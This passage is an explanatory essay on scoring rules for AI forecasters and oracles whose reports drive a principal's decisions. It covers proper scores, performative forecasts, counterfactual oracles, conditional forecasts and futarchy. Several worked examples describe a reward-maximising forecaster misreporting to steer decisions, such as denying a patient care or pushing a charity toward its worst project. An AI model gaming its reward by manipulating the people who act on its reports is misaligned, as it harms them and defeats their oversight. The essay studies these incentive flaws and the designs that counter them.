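# Paying an AI for forecasts that decide what you do: scoring rules when the principal acts on the report

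## The setting: a forecaster, a principal and a reward

A person choosing between courses of action often asks someone better informed what each would lead to. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) take the case of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy and wants to know how likely each is to turn a profit. The company would like to pay its adviser for accuracy. Statisticians have known since the 1950s how to do that for events the forecast doesn't affect, such as tomorrow's rain. They use formulas called scoring rules, which compare a stated probability with what then happened and set the reward so that the forecaster does best, on average, by stating what it believes. But the company uses the forecasts to choose its investment, and it can then check only the forecast about the one it chose. The economist Robin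 Hanson proposed markets in forecasts of this kind in 1999 without working out the incentives, and the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm began that work in 2010.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, came to the problem through a safety proposal called an *oracle AI*, which would make forecasts and answer questions but would not pursue goals of its own in the world. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, trace the idea to work by Armstrong and by Bostrom in the early 2010s. They note that such a system could be safer than an autonomous agent and still useful for many purposes, and that scoring rules could supply its objective. But people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers, so it still shapes what they do. If its training rewards some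 answers over others for reasons unrelated to truth, the bias affects their actions. Some forecasts also change the outcome they predict, as a published forecast of a bank run may. An oracle can be honest only if it has beliefs that its reports can match or fail to match, and Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly assume that it does.

### The order of events

Call the person or body that receives the forecasts the *principal*, and the AI system or human expert that supplies them the *forecaster*. Their dealings run in a fixed order:

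1. The principal announces a formula that will set the reward.
2. The forecaster submits its report.
3. The principal reads the report and acts.
4. One outcome follows, and she observes it.
5. She pays what the formula prescribes for that report and that outcome.

The forecaster has beliefs about what each action would lead to. The principal does not have these beliefs and cannot directly check whether the report matches them. Before it reports, the forecaster knows the reward formula and how the principal will turn its report into an action. Chen and colleagues assume it knows both, as do Chen and Kash (2011) in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. The principal never learns what would have happened had she acted otherwise, so the reward cannot depend on it. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer build this restriction into their account of a firm hiring a consultant.

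The theory assumes that the forecaster cares only about maximising its expected reward. It is risk-neutral, so it values a certain payment of 5 the same as an even chance of 0 or 10. It prefers one action to another only if that action promises it a higher reward. It also holds its beliefs from the start, so the principal need not pay for research. Risk neutrality is a mild assumption, since a principal who knows the forecaster's attitude to risk can usually rescale the payments to offset it. Assuming that the forecaster has no other preference between actions is much stronger, because real consultants often want a particular project to go ahead, and an AI system might have preferences of its own too. This assumption is still useful for diagnosis, because if a forecaster with no stake in the decision gains by misreporting, the reward formula is at fault.

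Economists study several neighbouring problems, which differ mainly in who can commit to what. In *cheap talk*, an informed sender addresses a receiver who cannot commit to rewarding the truth, and how much she learns depends on how far their interests agree. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will disclose, chosen to move the receiver towards the action the sender prefers. In the setting of this report, the principal commits to a payment, while the forecaster makes no promise about its report and prefers no action for its own sake. In *delegation*, the agent itself acts, whereas our forecaster can affect the future only through its report. Chen and colleagues contrast this with work by Shi, Conitzer and Guo on prediction markets whose traders can influence the outcome, such as employees who bet on a product's launch date and can delay the launch.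 The principal's power to commit is also limited. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, a firm can bind itself to a pay scheme, but once it has the report it always takes the action that looks best according to that report.

### Scoring rules

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that under the grading systems of the day, a forecaster could find it easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to analyse the weather, and might end up forecasting something other than what he expected. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he proposed a scheme meant to influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". It takes the forecast probability of each class of weather, subtracts 1 if that class occurred and 0 if it did not, squares the differences and adds them up. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.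 In his illustration, ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain averaged 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who gave a 30 percent chance of rain every time would have averaged 0.42.

For a general definition, let *f* be the reported probability that some event happens, and let *y* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule is a function *S*(*f*, *y*) that gives the reward. A forecaster who believes that the event has probability *p* expects to earn

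$$p\,S(f,1) + (1-p)\,S(f,0).$$

The rule is *proper* if, for every *p*, no report has a higher expected reward than *f* = *p*. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected reward. Chen and colleagues show the difference with a flat fee of $5. The fee is proper because lying can't raise it, but it gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate.

Two strictly proper rules dominate the literature. For a yes-or-no event, the *Brier score*, written as a reward, is −(*f* − *y*)², which is half of Brier's original sum with the sign reversed. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, observe that most recent statistical work treats scores as penalties to minimise, but rewards, where higher is better, are more natural for a forecaster under contract. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster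 gave to what actually happened, so it is ln *f* if the event occurs and ln(1 − *f*) if it does not. A forecaster that gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models is the log score with its sign reversed.

Suppose the forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7, and the principal pays by the Brier score. If it reports 0.7, it earns −0.09 when rain comes and −0.49 when it does not, which averages to 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, the two payments become −0.01 and −0.81, and the average falls to −0.25. Claiming certainty brings it down to −0.30. A little algebra gives the general pattern: the expected Brier score is

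$$-\,p(1-p) - (f-p)^2.$$

The forecaster controls only the second term, the squared distance between its report and its belief, and minimizes it by reporting truthfully. The log score ranks the same reports in the same order, with an expected score of about −0.61 for reporting 0.7 and −0.76 for reporting 0.9.

Plausible alternatives fail this test. For example, the principal could pay the forecaster the probability it gave to whatever happened, *f* for rain and 1 − *f* for a dry day. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, an honest report earns 0.58 on average and a report of 1 earns 0.70, so the forecaster should always claim to be certain of the more likely outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses the same fault in the version of this linear rule for continuous quantities, which encourages forecasters to put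 too much probability on the values they think most likely.

### What honest forecasts earn

McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 described the whole family of proper scoring rules by means of convex functions, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave the description a rigorous and more general form. A function is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangent lines, as with a bowl seen from the side. For a yes-or-no event, and leaving aside technical conditions on infinite scores, a scoring rule is proper exactly when one can write it as

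$$S(f,y) = G(f) + G'(f)\,(y-f),$$

where *G* is a convex function on the probabilities from 0 to 1 and *G*′ is its slope. (At a kink, any slope will do whose line stays below the curve.) The rule is strictly proper exactly when *G* is strictly convex, that is, when its graph has no straight stretches.

Geometrically, by reporting *f*, the forecaster selects the tangent to the curve *G* at *f*, and its expected reward is the height of that tangent at its true belief *p*. An honest report selects the tangent at *p* and so earns *G*(*p*). Any other report earns less, because its tangent lies below the curve at *p*. For the Brier score, *G*(*p*) = *p*² − *p*. The tangent at 0.9 has slope 0.8 and touches the curve at a height of −0.09, so its height at 0.7 is −0.09 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.25, the figure found above for the exaggerating forecaster.

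Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, give a short argument that every proper rule must come from a convex function. For any fixed report, the expected reward plotted against the forecaster's belief is a straight line, because an expectation is linear in the probabilities. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected reward at each belief equals the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is convex. The argument does not depend on anything specific to forecasting, and Frongillo and Kash use it to treat scoring rules and truthful mechanisms such as auctions together.

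So *G*(*p*) is what an honest forecaster with belief *p* expects to earn, and a strictly convex function cannot be constant. It follows that no strictly proper rule pays all honest forecasters alike. Under the two standard rules the expected rewards are:

| Belief that the event happens | Honest Brier score | Honest log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
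| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both curves reach their lowest point at 50 percent. Both rules are *symmetric*, meaning that they treat the event and its absence alike, so each curve is symmetric around 50 percent, and a strictly convex curve with that symmetry has its minimum there. An honest forecaster therefore expects a smaller reward for forecasting a coin toss than for forecasting a near-certainty. This was harmless for Brier's meteorologists because they had no control over how easy each day would be to forecast.

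Adding a bonus of 1 to the Brier score whenever the event happens moves the bottom of the curve from 50 percent to 0. A forecaster with belief *p* then expects an extra *p* whatever it reports, so honesty remains its only best policy. But *G* changes from *p*² − *p* to *p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0 and rises until *p* = 1. Waghmare and Ziegel class rules that differ only by such an outcome-dependent payment as equivalent. This is true for eliciting a belief about one given event, but it holds only if the forecaster cannot influence which event the principal tests.

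### Forecasts for each action

A principal choosing an action needs a *conditional forecast*, which gives, for each action, a probability distribution over outcomes if she takes it. The forecast can be written as a table with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. In the energy example of Chen and colleagues, the solar row gives profit a probability of 2/3 and loss 1/3, and the wind row gives 2/5 and 3/5. Each row sums to one, but the columns need not because the rows describe alternative futures, only one of which will happen.

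A *decision rule* turns the reported table into an action. The most obvious is the *max rule*, under which the principal takes the action whose reported forecast she likes best. If the only outcomes are success and failure, that is the action with the highest reported chance of success. If there are more outcomes, she can assign each a utility and take the action with the highest expected utility. A decision rule may also give each action a probability of being chosen. In an example from Chen and Kash, that probability is proportional to the action's reported chance of success. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a shorter report, in which the forecaster recommends one action and describes the likely outcomes of that action only. The principal then follows the recommendation. Chen and colleagues also call the reward formula a *decision scoring rule*, as Oesterheld and Conitzer do, but they define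 it for the full table rather than the shorter report.

A small example will serve for most of the theory. The principal can take action A or action B, and she wants success. The forecaster believes the following:

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If the forecaster reports this table truthfully, a principal who follows the max rule takes A and succeeds half the time. With B she would succeed a quarter of the time. Under the proportional rule she would take A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Whichever action she takes, she sees a single success or failure, which she can compare only with that action's row of the report.

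What does the forecaster expect to earn? Write *F* for the whole reported table, *f*ₐ for the success probability it gives for action *a*, *p*ₐ for the one the forecaster believes, and *D*ₐ(*F*) for the probability that the decision rule then selects *a*. If the principal scores the row she tests with an ordinary scoring rule *S*, the expected reward is

$$\sum_a D_a(F)\,\bigl[\,p_a\,S(f_a,1) + (1-p_a)\,S(f_a,0)\,\bigr].$$

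The expression in brackets is the expected score from ordinary forecasting. The weight in front of it is new and also depends on the report, so a reward for accuracy can distort the choice of action. Whether a scoring rule is proper in this setting therefore depends on the decision rule used with it. Chen and Kash call a scoring rule proper *for a given decision rule* if, whatever the forecaster believes, no false table earns it more in expectation than the true one.

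## Forecasts that change their outcome, and forecasts conditional on the action

A principal could skip the table of actions and just ask what will happen. But if she acts on the reply, the question may have no correct answer. Suppose a hospital asks an AI forecaster for each patient's risk of death and gives extra care only when the forecast risk exceeds 70 percent. One patient's risk is 10 percent with the extra care and 90 percent without it, and the forecaster has both figures. If it reports more than 70 percent, the patient gets the care and the true risk is 10 percent. If it reports 70 percent or less, the hospital withholds the care and the true risk is 90 percent, so no report can be correct.

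A forecast is *performative* if it affects the outcome it is about. Once the forecaster has reported *f*, it believes the event will happen with probability *p*(*f*). The report is correct if *p*(*f*) = *f*. Such a value of *f* is called a *fixed point* of the response *p*, and there is none in this patient's case.

A forecaster paid by the Brier score still has to report something. Its expected score is −*p*(1 − *p*) − (*f* − *p*)², and the first term is −0.09 whether the true risk is 10 or 90 percent, so only the distance between report and truth matters:

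| Report | Extra care? | True risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 90% | −0.73 |
| 70% | No | 90% | −0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 10% | −0.46 |
| 90% | Yes | 10% | −0.73 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting exactly 70 percent, the highest forecast at which the patient still doesn't get the care. Without it the patient will probably die, so the forecast is nearly right. A higher forecast would lead to care that saves the patient, and would therefore be further off. The log score favours the same report.

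### None, one or several correct forecasts

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, replied with fixed-point theorems. If the true probability *p*(*f*) varies continuously with the forecast *f*, its graph must meet the line *p*(*f*) = *f* somewhere between 0 and 1, so at least one correct forecast exists. The hospital's cut-off makes the response discontinuous, so the graph can jump over that line. If the hospital instead made the chance of extra care equal to the forecast risk, the patient's true risk would be 0.9 − 0.8*f*, and a forecast of 50 percent would be correct.

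More than one forecast can also be correct. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the response they assume, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each prove correct if published. An honest AI could therefore forecast that a run is likely or that it is unlikely, and honesty alone gives it no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run less likely.

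Randomising can make a weaker kind of correctness possible even when the response jumps. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find randomised forecasts that are *calibrated*, meaning they match outcomes on average, across any family of checks specified in advance. In the hospital, the forecaster could report 70 percent three times in four and slightly more than 70 percent the rest of the time. Patients like ours would then miss the care three times in four, and 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 percent of them would die. Anyone unable to tell the two reports apart would see forecasts that match the death rate. But the forecasts barely vary, so they don't help distinguish the patients who will die from those who will live. Perdomo shows more generally that a forecast can pass every such check while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

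Even a correct forecast may not be worth having. Zezulka and Genin (2025) discuss a model in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that gives pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death because doctors have always sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors began to admit only patients with a high predicted risk, they would send the asthmatics home, and more of them would die than the model predicted. To be accurate, a forecaster would have to report a moderate risk and hope that doctors responded with a moderate level of care, which would harm the patients.

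In other cases a harmful forecast comes true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours predict early death, but they also respond best to radiation. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit, they die sooner, and the model separates long from short survivors even better than before. The paper also proves, for a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions. The same forecasts can fit the outcomes in both periods only if using them did not change those outcomes.

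### Why proper scores miss the fixed points

Where a correct forecast does exist, one might expect a strictly proper score to lead the forecaster to it. In general it does not. In terms of the convex function *G* that defines a proper rule, a forecaster who reports *f* now expects

$$G(f) + G'(f)\,\bigl(p(f)-f\bigr).$$

If it raises its report slightly, this changes at the rate

$$G''(f)\,\bigl(p(f)-f\bigr) + G'(f)\,p'(f).$$

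The first term is the usual incentive for accuracy, and it is zero when the forecast is correct. The second term is the gain from making the outcome easier or harder to predict. It is zero only if a small change in the forecast would not change the outcome's probability, or if *G* is flat at that forecast, which for the Brier score means at 50 percent. At any other fixed point, the forecaster can raise its expected score by changing its forecast slightly.

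Suppose that each percentage point added to the forecast of a strike makes the strike a quarter of a point more likely, and that 70 percent is the only correct forecast. An honest report of 70 percent has an expected Brier score of −0.21. A report of 80 percent raises the true chance to 72.5 percent and has an expected score of −0.205, the highest possible. The forecaster loses a little by being inaccurate but gains more by making the outcome more predictable. The effect is larger in the bank example. If readers respond as Oesterheld and colleagues assume, the forecaster scores best by reporting that a run is certain. That report makes a run 94.6 percent likely and has an expected score of −0.054, compared with −0.09 for an honest report of 10 percent, which would leave the chance of a run at 10 percent.

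They prove that such cases are typical. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every fixed point strictly between the extremes, they construct a response that damps the forecaster's influence and has no other fixed point, yet makes a different report score higher. If the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that any such fixed point is the best report is zero.

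How large is the error? Setting the rate of change above to zero gives, for a yes-or-no event,

$$f - p(f) = p'(f)\,\frac{G'(f)}{G''(f)}.$$

Under the Brier score the right-hand side is *p*′(*f*) × (*f* − ½), so the error can't exceed half the strength of the forecaster's influence. In the strike example the error is 0.25 × 0.3, or 7.5 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound of this form for any number of outcomes. When the influence is below one, they also show that the distance from the report to the fixed point is at most the error bound divided by one minus the influence. For the strike that gives 10 points, which is the actual distance between the fixed point of 70% and the report of 80%.

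The formula also suggests reducing the error by choosing a rule whose *G* bends sharply relative to its slope. For an exponential function e^(*Kf*), the ratio of slope to bend is 1/*K*, so a large enough *K* makes the error as small as one likes. But the stakes then vary enormously with the forecast. To keep the error within one percentage point when the forecast can move the outcome one for one, *K* has to be 100, and the same small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 17 million times as much near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. An AI trained on such a score might learn to predict well in one range and hardly at all in another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially in a similar way. The exponential rule also gives the forecaster a strong preference among fixed points. In the bank example, it would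 favour the one at 90 percent, while its mirror image would favour the one at 10 percent. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and for weak influence the error is at least proportional to that influence.

For two outcomes and a linear response, the bound is tight as long as the influence is at most one half. In simulations with five outcomes, they drew 1,000 linear responses at random and obtained results for 948. Under the Brier score, the average distance between the best report and the truth was 0.100, about what results from shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the cases, the distance exceeded 0.138. The best report was on average 0.152 from the fixed point. These are toy models, and real forecasters may have far less influence, but the set-up was not tuned to produce large errors. The results also assume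 a forecaster that takes account of its own influence, whereas some training procedures settle on fixed points because they adjust the forecast while treating the outcome as given.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Another approach is to reward the AI only for forecasts that stay hidden and so can't influence the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle* that works this way. On a small random fraction of occasions, an automatic system withholds the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper rule. On all other occasions, the oracle receives zero reward and its episode ends before anyone reads the answer. It maximises its reward by predicting what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. Its answer can't affect that, so the usual argument for honesty applies again. It also gains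 nothing by manipulating its readers, provided it can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast became public, the company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. For example, if a company would earn 6 without a public forecast, the network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The only public forecast that would come true is 10.5.

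Whether such an answer helps depends on what people do without one. If the hospital withholds extra care by default, the counterfactual oracle reports a 90 percent risk, and the staff respond by giving the care, which lowers the risk to 10 percent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks generally want predictions they can make false by acting on them. But if the hospital gives the care by default, the oracle reports a 10 percent risk, and the staff conclude that the patient is in little danger and withdraw the care that kept the risk low. The asthma patients would be harmed in the same way.

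The design also loses information. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the principal must do without that answer, and the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. She can ask only questions that a machine can score without her help. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment on the hidden occasions. She also cannot put a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first would anticipate this and predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers disappear only inside the model that the system uses for planning. The principal then sees every answer, but the design depends on how well the model represents a world without them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that safety depends on the exact counterfactual, and that the versions researchers know how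 to build are less safe than some they don't know how to build.

### One forecast per action

In the hospital, the forecast affects the patient only through the decision about care. The principal can therefore ask for the risk under each decision:

| | Death | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Extra care | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| No extra care | 0.9 | 0.1 |

This table is correct whatever the hospital does with it. The report may determine whether the patient gets the care, but it can't change either row. It also contains what the hospital needs to know. Zezulka and Genin recommend forecasts of this kind for public services because officials who disagree about goals can all use them.

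Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, state the condition that makes this work. The action must screen off the forecast from the outcome, so that to someone who knows which action the principal took, the content of the forecast gives no further information about what will follow. With *F* for the reported table, *a* for the action and *y* for the outcome,

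$$P(y \mid a, F) = P(y \mid a).$$

They call this *forecast-invariance*. When it holds, the right-hand side is the only correct forecast. They also prove a converse. Suppose we know only which variables influence which. If the forecast can affect the outcome other than through the action, then under some mechanism consistent with that knowledge, no forecast is correct.

In their example, policymakers impose social distancing if a Covid forecast gives many infections a probability above one half. In a simplified world where distancing always prevents a wave of infections and a wave always occurs without it, every single-number forecast is wrong. The conditional forecast "few infections with distancing, many without" is correct, and policymakers who read it choose distancing. Climate scientists already make conditional forecasts when they project temperatures for several emission scenarios.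 Covid forecasters have also used a cruder method, predicting only a short way ahead, before any change of policy could take effect.

Conditioning forecasts on the action ensures that an accurate forecast exists, but the forecaster can still have an incentive to misreport in order to influence which action the principal takes (Hudson 2024, *Joint Scoring Rules*).

### Actions described too coarsely

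Forecast-invariance depends on how finely the principal describes her actions. Suppose she asks how likely she is to enjoy dinner at each of two restaurants. At the one by the harbour, a forecast above 70 percent makes her feel adventurous, and she orders the fish, which she would enjoy with probability 40 percent. Otherwise she orders the pasta, which she would enjoy with probability 90 percent. A forecast of 90 percent therefore leads her to the fish, and a forecast of 40 percent leads her to the pasta. No forecast for the harbour restaurant is correct, for the same reason as in the hospital, even though she asked for a forecast conditional on her choice of restaurant.

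She can fix this by listing each dish as a separate action, or by choosing a dish before she reads the forecast. A coarse description causes a problem only when her later choices respond to the forecast. If she tossed a coin to choose between the two dishes, regardless of the forecast, 65 percent would be a correct answer for the restaurant.

Large decisions involve many such choices. A company that reads an optimistic forecast for solar energy may give the solar project a bigger budget, better staff and more time, which all change its chance of profit. "Invest in solar" is then too coarse an action. Boeken and colleagues allow an action to be a bundle of several variables, so in principle the company can ask for a row for every combination of budget, staff and schedule. But the table grows quickly, and no one can list every later decision. The company could instead fix the follow-up decisions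 in advance, or keep the forecast from the people who will make them. Boeken and colleagues warn that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

### Actions that reveal hidden causes

An action can also be correlated with causes the forecaster does not see. Suppose half of the hospital's patients are severely ill and the other half mildly ill, and only the doctors can tell which. Extra care halves everyone's risk of death, from 80 to 40 percent for severe cases and from 10 to 5 percent for mild ones. The doctors give it to nine in ten severe cases and one in ten mild ones.

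| | Risk among patients who get this treatment | Risk if every patient got it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra care | 36.5% | 22.5% |
| No extra care | 17% | 45% |

The left column contains conditional probabilities and the right column contains causal effects. The hospital needs the effects to decide on a policy, and if it read the conditional probabilities as effects, it would abandon a treatment that saves lives. Careful wording of the question won't solve this, because the score depends on the patients the doctors actually treated. A forecaster that reports the true effect of care, 22.5 percent, has an expected Brier score about 0.02 worse per treated patient than one that reports 36.5 percent. If the doctors take the forecast into account, forecast-invariance also fails, because an alarming forecast would lead them to treat more of the mild cases and the death rate among treated patients would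 fall.

Critics of *futarchy*, Robin Hanson's proposal to govern by prediction markets, have made this objection for years. In these markets, traders bet on an outcome under each possible decision, and the market refunds bets on decisions nobody takes. The blogger Anders_H described the problem in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates it with bets on what Tesla's share price will be if the board fires Elon Musk and if it keeps him. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they might also take a firing as a sign that the head of the board was hostile enough to damage the company in other ways. The price conditional on a firing would then be low even if the firing itself would help.

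In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ, but only when the decision draws on information that isn't reflected in the prices. He therefore wants either the market to decide directly or the decision-makers to trade in it, which would reveal what they know. He also suggests randomly rejecting some proposals that the market would have accepted. He gives an example in which the prices wrongly favour keeping a chief executive, but he chose it as a worst case and considers such reversals rare.

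Dynomight replies that prices can mislead even when the market decides. In one example, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B always lands the same way, with a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher-priced contract, pay a dollar for heads and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B if they expect to learn which way it lands before the market closes. If B turns out to always land tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A instead, and bets on B are refunded. A reader, Bolton Bailey, ran the experiment with the truth about B revealed a day before closing, and traders bid B far above A.

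The revelation had corrected the price by closing time, so Dynomight proposed a version in which the market is as likely to close each day as coin B's nature is to be revealed. A contract on B is worth about 74 cents before any revelation, and if the market closes first, the organiser flips the worse coin. In this version B leads throughout, yet its price is still distorted, which answers a commenter who argued that the distortion should disappear once a contract looks likely to take effect. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that both versions give badly biased prices. He blames the bias on information that arrives after traders set prices but before the decision is made. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he would open a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option beside the two coins.

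*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that better timing is not enough. A market could approve a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square even if building it would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that the market would approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong, they take approval as a sign of a strong economy. Welfare conditional on approval is then higher than conditional on rejection, so the market approves the bull. The information is spread among the traders, and each treats the result as evidence of what the others know, so the problem arises even without an outside decision-maker who has secret information.

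Hanson's argument is stronger in principle. If the decision follows mechanically from the final prices, and every trader has seen those prices and learned all they can from them, then the decision gives traders no new information. The bronze bull example shows how much this assumes about the traders. They must learn from one another before the market closes, which is hardest when their information is scattered and a market would be most useful. There is little evidence from practice, as the essay acknowledges. It cites markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s on whether new car features would interest customers if the company tested them. The prices of the cheaper contracts were far too optimistic, as they would be if traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign of its merit. But Ford may have cancelled some of these bets instead of settling them, which could also explain the error.

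The principal's task is easier with a single AI forecaster than with a market. If she tells the forecaster everything she knows before it reports, and then follows her announced decision rule, the forecaster learns nothing from her choice beyond what its own report settled, so the conditional probability and the causal effect are the same. If she withholds information or keeps some discretion, each row of the table describes the cases in which she would choose that action, so she can't read it as the effect of choosing it.

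## Why rewarding accuracy can distort the choice, and how much honesty can be secured

Even when the forecaster knows the correct answer for every row of the table, whether it reports those answers depends on the reward. The principal in the earlier example is choosing between action A, which would succeed with probability 0.5, and action B, which would succeed with probability 0.25. She follows the max rule and pays the Brier score on the forecast for the action she takes.

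An honest report leads her to A and earns the forecaster −0.25. Suppose it reports 0.2 for A instead and leaves B at the true 0.25. Now B looks better, so she takes B, and the forecaster expects

$$0.25\times(-0.5625)+0.75\times(-0.0625)=-0.1875,$$

or about −0.19. The lie raises its expected score by about 0.06 and lowers her chance of success by 25 percentage points.

She can't discover that the forecast for A is false, because she never takes A. The forecast for B is true, so if the same situation arose a hundred times, B would succeed about 25 times, as forecast. Anyone who compared the forecasts with the outcomes would find that they matched closely.

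The example comes from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), which uses the log score. In natural logs, the expected score is −0.693 for an honest report and −0.562 for the lie. Othman and Sandholm use base-10 logs and add one, which gives about 0.70 and 0.76, but the lie still scores higher.

The incentive comes from the term −*p*(1 − *p*) in the expected Brier score, which a forecaster ordinarily can't change. Here the report determines which action's *p* counts, so the forecaster can raise that term by sending the principal to an action whose outcome is easier to predict. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster that finds traffic on Route A hard to predict can announce a terrible jam there. The drivers all take Route B, where the forecast is accurate, and nobody finds out that Route A would have been clear.

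The forecaster could also have made B look better by overstating it, but the principal would then take B and score the false forecast. Reporting B at 0.51 and A truthfully has an expected score of −0.255, slightly worse than honest reporting. Understating A carries no such penalty, because the principal then rejects A and never scores the forecast for it. Under the max rule, a forecaster paid for accuracy will therefore be too pessimistic about the actions the principal rejects and accurate about the one the principal takes.

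### When the distortion appears

The forecaster can understate the better actions' chances of success to steer a max-rule principal to any action that has some chance of success. It will choose the action for which an honest forecast earns the highest expected score. Under the Brier score, the log score or any other symmetric rule for two outcomes, that is the action whose chance of success is farthest from 50 percent.

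Sometimes this is also the best action. In the energy example, solar has a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. Honest forecasts would earn an expected Brier score of −0.22 for solar and −0.24 for wind, so the forecaster has no reason to mislead the company. If every action is more likely than not to succeed, the best one is also the most predictable, and a symmetric rule does no harm.

Long shots are the opposite case. Suppose a charity must fund one of three research projects, with chances of success of 20, 10 and 5 percent. Honest forecasts would earn −0.16, −0.09 and −0.05 on average, so the forecaster steers the charity to the worst project. When all the chances are below one half, a symmetric rule always favours the worst action, because it is the most likely to fail.

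The forecaster's gain also bears no relation to the principal's loss. An action that succeeds 99 percent of the time has an expected Brier score of −0.0099, while one that succeeds once in a million tries has an expected score of almost zero. A forecaster that cares only about its score would steer the principal from the first action to the second to gain about 0.01. In Hudson's hospital example, extra care would cut a patient's risk of death from 90 to 20 percent. The forecaster does best by reporting the true 90 percent risk without care and an even higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, the forecaster's expected score rises from −0.16 to −0.09, and the patient's chance of survival falls from 80 to 10 percent.

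Chen and Kash describe a decision rule under which the principal takes the action whose chance of success is farthest from 0.5. A symmetric quadratic score does suit this rule, but they call the rule strange, and few principals would want it. Yet a principal who pays by the Brier score and takes the action that looks best ends up with the same choices as if she had adopted the rule.

### Four notions of honesty

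A reward can fail to make the whole table honest and still be useful, so the theory distinguishes several properties.

Under a *strictly proper* rule, the forecaster does best only by reporting the true table. The principal can then trust every row, so she takes the action she would take if she had the forecaster's beliefs.

A *quasi-strictly proper* rule meets a weaker requirement. The true table must still be a best report, and any table that is false about an action she might take as a result must earn strictly less. Falsehoods about the other actions can never increase the expected reward, but they need not reduce it. Othman and Sandholm introduced the idea, and Chen and Kash corrected the definition, which failed when two actions tied. If both actions succeed half the time, the forecaster can report 0.4 for the first and 0.5 for the second and expect the same reward as for an honest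 report. The original definition required this false report to earn strictly less, so Othman and Sandholm's own scoring rule did not satisfy it. The corrected definition requires truth only about the actions that the submitted table might lead to. Here that is the second action, and its forecast is true.

Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every action that the principal has some chance of taking after reading it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about all the other actions. A scoring rule is *observationally proper* if at least one best report is observationally correct, and *observationally strictly proper* if every best report is. The counterfactual versions are defined the same way. A rule is *quasi-strictly proper* if it is observationally strictly proper and counterfactually proper.

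| Property of the reward | The forecaster's best reports | What the principal can trust |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly proper | Only the true table | Every row, and therefore the choice |
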